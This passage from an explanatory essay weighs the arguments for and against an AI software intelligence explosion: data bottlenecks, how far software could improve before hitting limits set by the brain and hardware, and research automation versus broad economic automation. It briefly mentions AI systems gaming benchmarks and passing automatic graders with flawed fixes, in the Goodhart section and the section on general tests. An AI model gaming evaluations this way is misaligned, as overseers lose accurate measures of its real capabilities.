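The two-thirds share is probably too high for frontier models. The largest runs behind it used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Han and Patel point out that much research on model design made bigger runs possible, a benefit that small runs can't show. Small models also gain more from careful filtering because they can absorb less. The share depends on the choice of tests too. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-based one, probably because such text hardly helps with the test questions.

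Han and Patel concluded that the gains from data and from recipes were mostly independent, because adding the two effects together explained 88% of the variation in scores at one size of run. If they were independent, the gains should multiply to about 44-fold. But the 2025 recipe and data together improved on those of 2019 by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Either the gains overlap a good deal or the separate estimates are rough.

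In November, Patel said the study showed that data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data (training material generated by AI). But the study tested only the filtering and selection of existing text. Whether synthetic data can replace new human writing matters more for a software explosion, and Han and Patel left that question for future research.

### Why both sides cite the finding

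Skeptics point out that filtering uses up a finite stock of text. They also see the finding as a sign that AI hasn't become much better at learning. Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a person takes in about 200 million words before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The gap is roughly a factor of 100,000 to a million.

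Bigger models need less data, but Patel argued that size alone could never close the gap. The Chinchilla study described loss as

loss = floor + a/N^p + b/D^q

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of text. When a company divides its compute optimally between the two, p·a/N^p equals q·b/D^q. An infinitely large model would remove the a/N^p term, and could then reach the same loss with less text by a factor of

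(1 + q/p)^(1/q)

With the study's exponents, p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Patel inferred that people learn in a fundamentally different way, and that scaling up today's methods can't match it.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate from August 2026, Greenblatt argued for the proponents that better web datasets came from machine learning research. Researchers thought of a filter, trained a model on the filtered data and checked whether it did better. This work requires chips but not experts in law or medicine. Automated researchers could test far more filters than people can, though they would also use up the web sooner. Ho adds that progress through data may depend less on larger training runs, so better practice environments for reinforcement learning might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

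Patel objected in August that AI companies also buy enormous amounts of work from human experts, who write sample answers and build practice tasks. Greenblatt thought that removing the last two doublings of this data would make little difference, and noted that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on the data. Patel answered that oil is about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that an input can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending, but neither man had evidence on how well models would perform without the experts' work.

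Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) that expertise is a serious limit. For example, to train models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs specialists in attacking models, and only a limited number are available to hire.

### The "Goodhart singularity"

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, applies this law to automated research. He accepts that AI may take over AI research but denies that an isolated data centre would then quickly produce superintelligence in every field. He expects AI there to keep improving on its benchmarks without becoming much more capable at other tasks.

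Reed's argument starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Because code is text, programmers have left a vast record of the work itself, whereas the record of most other work consists of descriptions and advice. For example, Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. A more efficient learner would get more from each example, but Reed argues that many tasks have no examples.

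He thinks simulation wouldn't help much, because a system that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is right. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs. Reed also thinks some information doesn't exist until AI acts in the world, such as how customers or voters will respond to something new.

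This argument is about how broad the AI's abilities would become, and most of it could be true even if r were well above 1. AI companies do AI research every day, so automated researchers would be working on the real task. Reed has since gone further, telling Transformer that the need for data would slow the research too. He said that designing experiments and running huge computing clusters take skills that people have mostly never written down.

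Greenblatt expects skills to carry over better than Reed does. He would train AI in many different unfamiliar situations where it had to work out what was going on and learn quickly from mistakes, so that it could later learn a new job while doing it. He notes that models have improved a lot since GPT-4, even at work that is hard to grade, such as essay writing. But that improvement happened while millions of people were using the models and companies were paying experts for data, so it doesn't show how far skills would carry over from a closed data centre.

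### Whether general tests are enough

Patel's main proposal was to measure loss on text held back from training. He also proposed measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is finding measures a system can't cheat on, which applies Goodhart's law to AI research itself. She added that defining such measures takes data and practice environments.

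These tests are harder to game than a fixed set of exam questions, because a developer can keep making new video games and a proof is either valid or not. But held-out loss, which Patel considers the most reliable measure, works best for comparing models trained on the same data. Han and Patel couldn't use it in their study because the training data varied, so they relied on benchmarks to measure the kind of improvement they found most important.

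Patel had also made a point in August that supports Wu. He said OpenAI's staff learned that GPT-4.5 was disappointing by trying to use it, and he doubted that an AI in a closed environment could find out how well its successor would run a business. His November tests cover the ability to learn and reason. They would identify a model that had only memorised benchmark answers, but they would give little evidence of whether it could manage people or negotiate.

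When Patel's colleague Max Farrens asked where the data would come from, Patel cited the study with Han. The study shows that machine learning researchers can improve a dataset without being experts in its subject, but not that they could create the data if the web didn't already exist.

### Davidson's case that data would only slow an explosion

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed answer in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He grants that a lack of data could significantly delay the full automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research taste, and might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Once AI research is fully automated, he expects data problems to slow a software explosion but not to stop it from accelerating.

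Davidson doesn't think software progress requires ever more data. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, a company couldn't train on ever larger datasets anyway. Some improvements depend on scale, and these often need more data as well as more compute. Davidson treats this dependence as a compute problem and accepts that it could prevent an explosion.

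Better data is harder to get. Until now, companies have mostly drawn on human work and expertise, by filtering text, paying experts or having AI rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it must create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Davidson thinks this is possible because setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it. It would be slower, but he argues that it would slow every later stage by about the same factor. If AI would otherwise have taken four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more to become superintelligent, it might take six months and then one and a half.

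The arithmetic is right if the handicap stays constant, but Davidson has no data showing that it would. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the difficulty of making better data rose by an extra third with each doubling, progress would stop accelerating. In the worst case, the gains from filtering would end and nothing would replace them. If the estimates of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains are accurate, only about a third of past progress would then continue, and Davidson's r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.4.

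Davidson also considers the opposite possibility. Data may have become harder to improve as it approached the level of the best experts. If so, this has already slowed past progress, and the slowdown might end once AI passed those experts. He thinks a one-time slowdown is more likely. He adds that data in many fields is already close to expert level, so if software progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

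He also worries about what he calls a paradigm tax. Today's AI understands transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a replacement, only a few write-ups will exist, which won't be enough for a system that needs far more examples than a person does. AI might match human researchers on current methods, then fall behind them on its own inventions. Davidson expects companies to overcome this by generating large amounts of teaching material and improving how AI learns, though both would take time and compute.

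One of Forethought's readers suggested that AI's need for many examples could prevent an explosion rather than just slow it. Good research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI may need to learn from as few examples as people do before progress can accelerate at all. In reply to a similar objection, Davidson says AI could make up for slow learning with constant testing and enormous amounts of thinking. Both would use the same scarce chips as its experiments.

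Davidson would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. But taking twice as long would stretch the nine doublings calculated by Chan and colleagues from 17 months to 34, close to the roughly 40 months they would take at today's pace.

To explain how AI would learn other jobs afterwards, Davidson separates a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. Human learning evolved for survival, yet it also turned out to work for string theory. Companies could also test a new learning method on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, whereas human learning evolved without such tests. Reed replies that human learning evolved in a whole world of varied problems, and doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning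 method was best without such a world.

Davidson expects that AI will need data from outside the data centre to learn some jobs. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each occupation after four months. Firms might refuse to share what makes them competitive, but he thinks high payments or exclusive deals would persuade many of them. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first batch of data wouldn't work, and that such problems could add several years. McIntyre says recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson's timetable therefore depends on the explosion first producing an AI that can learn from messy data as well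 as a person does.

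## How far software could improve before it reaches a limit

A software explosion would end even if it had all the data and experiments it needed. A fixed stock of chips can do only so many calculations a second, and no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a leading scientist. As software approaches the limit of what the chips can do, r falls below 1 and progress slows. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives smartphones as an example of a feedback loop that reached a limit. Their sales and capabilities both grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated.

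How much an explosion would matter depends on how far software is from its limit. If software could get only ten times better after full automation, even very high returns would produce little more than three doublings. If it could get ten billion times better, the same returns could take AI far beyond human ability on chips companies already had.

### The estimate from the human brain

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden made the most detailed estimate of how far software could improve before it reaches a limit. They think it could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. To get this range, they compare AI with the human brain and then ask how much better than the brain a learner could be.

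They assume the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person has used about 10^24 operations to learn by the age of 30. They assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10^28 operations to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest developer could manage by 2030. They also assume that, once trained, it does as much research per operation as an expert's brain. Such an AI would need 10,000 times as much computation to learn as a person, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Since both figures are uncertain, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude. If 10^27 operations were enough for full automation, the gap would be one order smaller.

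They then list ways in which a learner could beat the brain, with a guess at how much each would save.

| Improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 times | 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 times | 100 times |
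| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 times | 30 times |
| Copies that share information directly instead of talking | 3 times | 10 times |

Some of these have a clear rationale, even if the numbers don't. A machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day learning things relevant to the job. Signals cross the brain slowly. Each synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, whereas AI training adjusts a whole network at once. The human genome holds at most about a billion bits, which limits how complex a learning algorithm it can encode.

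Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extreme and worried about counting some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

Effective compute for training has grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress. Part of that progress came from growth in chips, and they credit software with half, so gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would take 12 to 32 years at the recent pace of software alone. They use the estimate to forecast how many years of AI progress an explosion would compress into one year, and put the chance of more than ten at about 20%.

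Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that gains this large would far exceed anything on record. Even Ho's estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023, a 22,000-fold gain, is only a little over four orders of magnitude. The conversion into years also assumes that each further tenfold gain would improve AI as much as earlier ones did.

The estimate covers how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute. Davidson and Houlden expect much less room to reduce the compute needed to train equally capable AI, because nobody could train a human-level system with only the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token. This limits Davidson's idea that a company unable to run enough experiments could keep its models' capability fixed and train them with less and less compute.

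### A brain the size of a honeybee's

The largest item in the table comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain as a network with 10^14 parameters, one per synapse, that receives one data point a second for 30 years. The law implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so a network that size should get about two million times as much data as the brain does. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain's loss with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

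James Tillman doubts this step. Forethought's podcast of 18 November 2026 discussed the ideal brain it implies, which would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The brain could be that small because, under the law, more experience can make up for a smaller network. Applying the published formula to the 10^24 operations of a human lifetime gives a similar but less extreme result. The best network would have about 40 billion parameters, one for every 2,400 human synapses, and would need about 130,000 years of experience at one data point a second.

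AI can get that much experience easily, since it can read trillions of words in a few months. The small brain is less plausible, partly because developers have already built something like it that fell far short of a human expert. That model, Meta's Llama 2, was released in 2023. It had 70 billion parameters and took nearly 10^24 operations to train on two trillion tokens.

Davidson and Houlden could reply that Llama 2 had good proportions but a much worse learning algorithm than the brain's. The brain's algorithm would then have to be 8.5 orders of magnitude better than the transformer, which is the four they start with plus the 4.5 that the brain supposedly wastes. The formula also predicts that a network with the brain's size and experience would do about as well as a network smaller than the largest GPT-2, with 250 million parameters and 8 billion tokens of training data. People are much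 more capable than that, so a law fitted to transformers probably doesn't describe brains. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that the brain's best proportions could be completely different.

Without this item, software would still have a lot of room to improve. The other six, most of which are also guesses, multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude. That makes the total 5 to 15, or 5 to 11 if Davidson and Houlden still subtracted four from the upper end for double counting.

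### Whether people really learn more from less

Researchers also disagree about why people seem to need so much less data than AI. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, put the gap at a factor of a million, the top of Patel's range. By their count, a person has about 100 trillion synapses and learns from 200 million tokens, which is 500,000 synapses per token. They conclude that AI networks are much too small for their data, rather than that the brain is too big for its experience.

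In their experiments, models trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset. The best model size kept growing with compute, as long as training discouraged large parameter values much more strongly in bigger models to stop them memorising the data. Extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, their formula gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's, spread over several models that work together. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, had already speculated that very large networks trained in unusually big steps might stop memorising and start generalising as people do.

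Chinchilla is about how best to use a fixed amount of compute when new text is plentiful. Animals, by contrast, must learn as much as possible from one short life. A brain with far more synapses than data points may be a good solution to that problem, but copying it in a software explosion would take a lot of compute. The 10^29 operations in Vegesna and colleagues' extrapolation are ten times what Davidson and Houlden assume for training the first fully automated researcher.

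The size of the gap also depends on what counts as data. The 200 million tokens leave out nearly everything that children see, hear and touch. They also leave out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, while a language model starts with random parameters. Some of a frontier model's extra training data goes into learning far more facts than any person knows. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Joseph Henrich's work on culture, argues that data fundamentally limits intelligence. If people owe much of their ability to what earlier generations worked out, some of their apparent efficiency comes from good teaching material.

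None of this explains why a person can pick up an unfamiliar job from a few examples and today's AI often can't. In Forethought's report on data, Davidson grants that current algorithms need very large amounts of data, but he expects automated researchers to invent one that doesn't. *Foom & Doom 1* goes further, predicting that someone will discover a fairly simple "core of intelligence" and that a far more compute-efficient kind of AI will suddenly appear. It cites the brain as proof that such a thing can exist.

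A large gap therefore supports both skeptics who think today's AI lacks something important and proponents who think software can still improve a lot. If much of the gap comes from counting the wrong things, AI is already closer to the brain's efficiency than the gap suggests, and the first two to six orders of magnitude in Davidson and Houlden's estimate shrink.

### How returns fall on the way

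Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Halfway there, in orders of magnitude, r is half its starting value. Progress therefore stops accelerating well before software stops improving. If the ceiling is D orders of magnitude away and r starts above 1, progress accelerates for

D · (1 − 1/r)

orders of magnitude. The table gives this distance for several ceilings. A ceiling of four would mean that software could never learn more efficiently than the brain.

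| r at full automation | Ceiling 4 orders away | 6 orders | 11 orders | 16 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

With their central values (an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away), progress would accelerate until software was about 70 times better. Software would then keep improving for another nine orders of magnitude, but more and more slowly.

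Davidson and Houlden chose this gradual decline in returns for convenience and say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In that case, progress would accelerate for ten orders of magnitude instead of 1.8, even with an r of only 1.2. Returns could also collapse early, for example if most of the remaining improvements needed enormous experiments. When r starts only slightly above 1, how returns decline matters more than how high the ceiling is.

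Steeply diminishing returns can also prevent an explosion, even if there is no ceiling. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes what would happen if designing better machines were like chess, where each increase in computing power helps less than the last. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it would be roughly proportional to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

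The limit may also be higher for a company with more compute, if Tillman is right that larger training runs make a richer set of improvements possible. In Forethought's notes on scale, he points out that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. There is also probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten.

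### Which skeptics expect a near ceiling

Only a few skeptics base their case on the limit being close. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the physical limits of efficiency, and concludes that if he is wrong, there is little or no room for recursive self-improvement. A sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, adds that programmers such as John Carmack, known for the graphics of early 3D games, quickly found nearly the best possible software for each new generation of hardware.

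Those games had to run well on one kind of machine, and the programmers knew what the result should look like, whereas nobody knows what the best learning algorithm looks like. Even if nothing could learn more efficiently than the brain, AI that starts out two to six orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain would have that much room to improve.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts the limit within about a factor of ten of human knowledge. But its leading argument is that chips are improving more slowly than they used to, and a software explosion doesn't need better chips.

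The better-known skeptics could accept a ceiling 16 orders of magnitude away without changing their conclusions, because they rely on other obstacles. Davidson and Houlden contrast their estimate with the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last more than one order of magnitude. Epoch AI based its case for an early stall on the scarcity of compute for experiments, which could stop progress far below the ceiling. Naam argues that the feedback loop is weak, Lambert points to friction, and Tom Reed, in comments to Transformer, pointed to the need for data.

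In the September conversation that Patel published, Charlie O'Neill worried that AI researchers might keep refining today's approach when they needed a different one. Software could then have a lot of room to improve, but they might fail to use it. Davidson and Houlden leave this possibility out of their model, along with the chance that superhuman AI finds an entirely new way to make progress. They say their forecasts therefore understate the likelihood of both very small and very large explosions.

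## Whether AI's largest effects come from automating research or the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would get far, and think people overrate what automated research would be worth. Their 2025 Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, argues that AI will matter mainly because it does ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had described AI's benefits largely in terms of research, and to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who expected AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass everything else.

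If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI will change most people's working lives before it can take over research, and the public will have warning. In a software explosion, the biggest changes would start inside a few AI companies, perhaps before most other jobs had changed much.

### How much research contributes to growth

Erdil and Barnett estimate that research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour of work. From 1988 to 2022, productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of that to research funded by private companies, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much. Roughly half of the growth came from investment that gave each worker more equipment and other capital. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much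 of the rest. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital, compared with $1 trillion in private research.

A fifth is probably too low an estimate of research's share, since companies buy new machines partly because research has made them worth buying. In the standard model of economic growth, if labour receives 60% of income, 0.4 percentage points of growth from research lead to about 0.67 points once companies have invested in response. That would raise research's share to about 35%, still a minority.

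Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times as much as 1% more research does. Some economists assume that research drives all productivity growth that doesn't come from investment. Erdil and Barnett consider this assumption unsupported, but note that even if it were true, 1% more research would raise output by only 0.3%.

These figures compare equal percentage increases, but research employs far fewer people. Erdil and Barnett estimate that total spending on labour is about 20 times spending on research labour. AI workers equal in number to 5% of the labour force could therefore either increase ordinary labour by 5% or double the number of researchers. The table applies their figures to larger numbers of AI workers and shows total output as a multiple of today's.

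| AI workers relative to today's labour force | All in ordinary jobs | All in research, if 1% more adds 0.12% | All in research, if 1% more adds 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Equal | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 9 times | 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

On Erdil and Barnett's own estimate (the 0.12% column), the first AI workers would do more good in research, while a workforce as large as today's would do more in ordinary jobs. On the higher estimate, AI workers would do more good in research in every row. But the calculation overstates the value of research because it treats research as labour alone, and 180 times as many chemists would achieve little in today's laboratories. The gains from research would also take years to arrive.

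Companies might not use AI for research even where society would gain most from it, because others get most of the benefit of a typical discovery. Erdil and Barnett give this as another reason to expect AI to earn most of its revenue outside research. The argument is weaker for AI companies, which can keep an improved training method secret and use it in their own next model.

### Which jobs AI could take over first

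Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs too. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks on a government list of what medical scientists do, including only one of the five most important. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work required physical presence or skilled use of a computer over long projects.

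They infer from this that AI will gradually learn more tasks, mainly because companies build more computing capacity, and that businesses will put it to work in one occupation after another. Several waves of automation would displace workers and change public opinion before AI greatly sped up science or economic growth. Even then, AI would contribute mostly by doing ordinary work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. Erdil and Barnett think a much larger economy could reinvest its output and grow at least ten times as fast as today's. This "general automation explosion", as they call it, would rely on building more factories and chips, so it could happen even if a software explosion were impossible.

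The list of tasks is good evidence about medicine but poor evidence about AI research, because AI research doesn't involve tissue samples. Epoch AI has since drafted a list of over sixty AI research tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These ratings are judgements, but they are more relevant to AI research. The other half of the argument is stronger, because AI research requires planning, coordination and persistence over months, and an AI with those abilities could probably also do many office jobs.

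Even so, AI companies could adopt it years before other employers. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them would save a lot even if the first capable systems cost a great deal to run. A mistake in a test run wastes some computing time, whereas a mistake in surgery can kill someone. No regulator has to approve an AI system before it edits a training program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. So even if AI became able to do accounting and AI research in the same month, it might take over the research within weeks and the accounting over many years.

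### Why the totals may mislead

The growth statistics measure what today's researchers contribute, but full automation would multiply their number. If AI made all research ten times as productive, research would add 4 percentage points a year to growth instead of the 0.4 that Erdil and Barnett estimate, and it would account for almost three quarters of total growth if the other sources stayed the same. This would take about 46 times as many researchers if they get in one another's way as much as Davidson and Houlden assume (λ = 0.6). Erdil and Barnett accept that AI used only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think the same AI would be worth more in other work.

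An average over all research is also a poor guide to any one field, because a field can improve extremely quickly and still be too small to show up in the growth statistics. Epoch AI estimated r, the return to research, at only about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole but around 1 for several kinds of software. AI software has, by some estimates, become at least a few times more efficient every year, while research adds less than half a percent a year to national productivity.

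Economists also distinguish between innovations that raise growth temporarily and those that keep raising it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, explain that a typical labour-saving invention speeds up productivity growth while it spreads, but the effect fades once everyone who wants the invention has it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and inventions that improve the process of inventing are exceptions. AI could be both. If so, ordinary automation might raise output more over one year, and automating research might raise it more over thirty.

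AI research could also be worth more than one would estimate from statistics on today's jobs if better learning methods spread to other work, as Dwarkesh Patel expects. He grants that information technology is only about 1% of the economy, and that the well-defined coding tasks AI does best are a small part of that. But companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other things.

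*Lab vs. Life*, a critique of the view that the economy will absorb AI slowly, notes that an AI trained to be a superhuman programmer might pick up general skills, such as planning its work, that would help it in other jobs. This has already happened to some extent, but under conditions that would not hold in a closed data centre. Tom Reed expects the lack of real-world data there to keep AI's skills narrow.

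Cunningham and colleagues model both possibilities by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster with little effect on the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities would also accelerate only if better algorithms kept improving them fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues think that rate of improvement could fall if scaling alone were enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms while other skills still lacked data.

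### How quickly the economy can adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace of AI research matters much less than proponents suppose. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their position that AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, and that most of the limits on its power lie outside the AI itself. An AI that improved its own design would still face those limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor say little about self-improvement, although their critics regard it as the main point of disagreement.

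In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes four stages between an advance in AI and its full effect. Companies develop a more capable model, turn it into a useful product, and find early users who learn what it is good for. Then whole organisations rearrange their work around it, which he expects to take decades. He compares this to the adoption of electricity. Factory owners at first replaced their steam boilers with electric generators and gained little. It took them another 40 years to learn to lay out factories around assembly lines, with power wherever they needed it, and to hire and train workers accordingly.

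He also thinks AI is less reliable than its test scores suggest. An agent that completes 70% of tasks might succeed at the same 70% every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it useless for many purposes. When his team tested models released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Other obstacles lie outside AI. A clinical trial can need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, however quickly someone designs the drug.

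In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, replied that the most eager users will determine how fast AI spreads. The group granted that hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting sepsis, but cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to arrange it. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

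Surveys of AI adoption count a doctor who asks one question a month as a user. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project objects that hours aren't the right measure either, because one short conversation could shape a government's tariff policy.

Its more important reply is that an explosion requires only the AI companies themselves to adopt AI. They face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start on the day a model is ready. This answers Narayanan and Kapoor on whether software could accelerate, but not on how soon everyone else would feel the effects. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to overcome later obstacles too, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. That might speed up a drug's approval, but testing whether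 the drug works in patients would still take time.

Narayanan has also argued that the outside world limits how fast developers can improve AI, as well as how fast people can adopt it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarises his reasoning with the example of an agent that books travel. The agent has to fail with real customers before it can learn from its mistakes, and customers may not want to be test subjects. This limit applies much less to AI research, because an AI that designs training methods can fail on a company's own chips.

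Slow adoption would also be a problem for Erdil and Barnett, since the explosion they describe requires AI to spread through the economy. Tasks that AI can't do would be a problem for them too. The economists Jones and Tonetti model the automation of both ordinary production and research, and find that growth accelerates very slowly because the tasks that people still do hold back everything else. In an earlier version of the work, they calculated that faster growth would make output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060.

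They calibrate their model to the historical record, in which machines took over tasks gradually. If AI learned nearly every task within a few years, the remaining weak links could disappear much sooner than they would at the historical pace.

### Where AI is used in 2026

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to work through a wide range of conventional jobs before it mastered research, but that order has not held up well so far. AI has made its most striking progress in mathematics and programming, and AI companies have handed much of their own coding to it. Narayanan reports that the number of radiologists has grown despite a famous prediction that AI would replace them, and that employment of translators is roughly stable even though AI came close to human quality in translation nearly a decade ago. But AI hasn't taken over all of AI research either, so a wave of office automation could still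 come first, as Erdil and Barnett predicted.

Software engineering, the occupation that has adopted AI fastest, gives more support to Narayanan. In a September post, he wrote that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and release software moderately faster, but that it is unclear how much their users have gained. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish 1.5 times as fast.

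AI research may have a similar structure. Narayanan expects that even once AI does every well-defined task, people will keep doing the work they can't specify clearly enough to hand over. But this is an objection to full automation, and it would no longer apply if AI also learned to do the work that connects those tasks.

Broad use also matters to AI research because it helps pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings a company more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which in turn improve the AI. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening within individual companies, whatever the effect on the economy as a whole. Much of the compute then goes to research. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model,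 and only 10% to final training runs.

This fits Erdil and Barnett's picture of the years before full automation, when companies need paying customers, or investors who expect them to find some, to keep expanding. That need matters less afterwards. A company that already owned enough chips could run millions of AI researchers for a year without buying more, as long as it could pay for electricity and staff. But it would have to choose how many chips to divert from serving customers, and if broad automation is as profitable as Erdil and Barnett think, each chip used for research would cost the company more in lost sales.

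### How both can be true

Someone can agree that ordinary work will be the larger source of value and still expect a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' full condition for AI progress to accelerate without outside help shows why. In simplified form it is:

software loop + training loop + research-compute loop > 1

In the software loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then improves the algorithms further. In the training loop, AI increases revenue or economic output, which pays for more data and training compute. In the research-compute loop, the added revenue or output pays for more compute to run experiments and automated researchers. How much AI adds to revenue or output therefore affects the training and research-compute loops but not the software loop.

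A software explosion requires the strength of the software loop to exceed 1 by itself. If it were 1.2, software would accelerate even if AI had not yet added anything to economic output. If it were 0.6 and the other two loops added 0.5, progress would still accelerate, but only while companies kept adding chips and data. Erdil and Barnett's growth statistics can't distinguish between these cases. Their separate argument about scarce compute for experiments is relevant to the strength of the software loop, and its validity doesn't depend on research's share of the economy.

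Erdil and Barnett could also be right that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation, even if a software explosion is what makes that automation possible, as proponents argue. Suppose a software explosion lasted a year and produced AI that could do almost any job, and businesses then spent ten years putting it to work. Most of the growth over the whole period would come from automating work such as accounting, transport and retail.

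In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: rapid self-improvement, superintelligence soon afterwards, and a transformed world shortly after that. Narayanan makes a similar distinction. He accepts that a company might achieve self-improvement in the lab, though he thinks it might amount to little more than an automated search for better settings, and he denies that it would immediately put people out of work.

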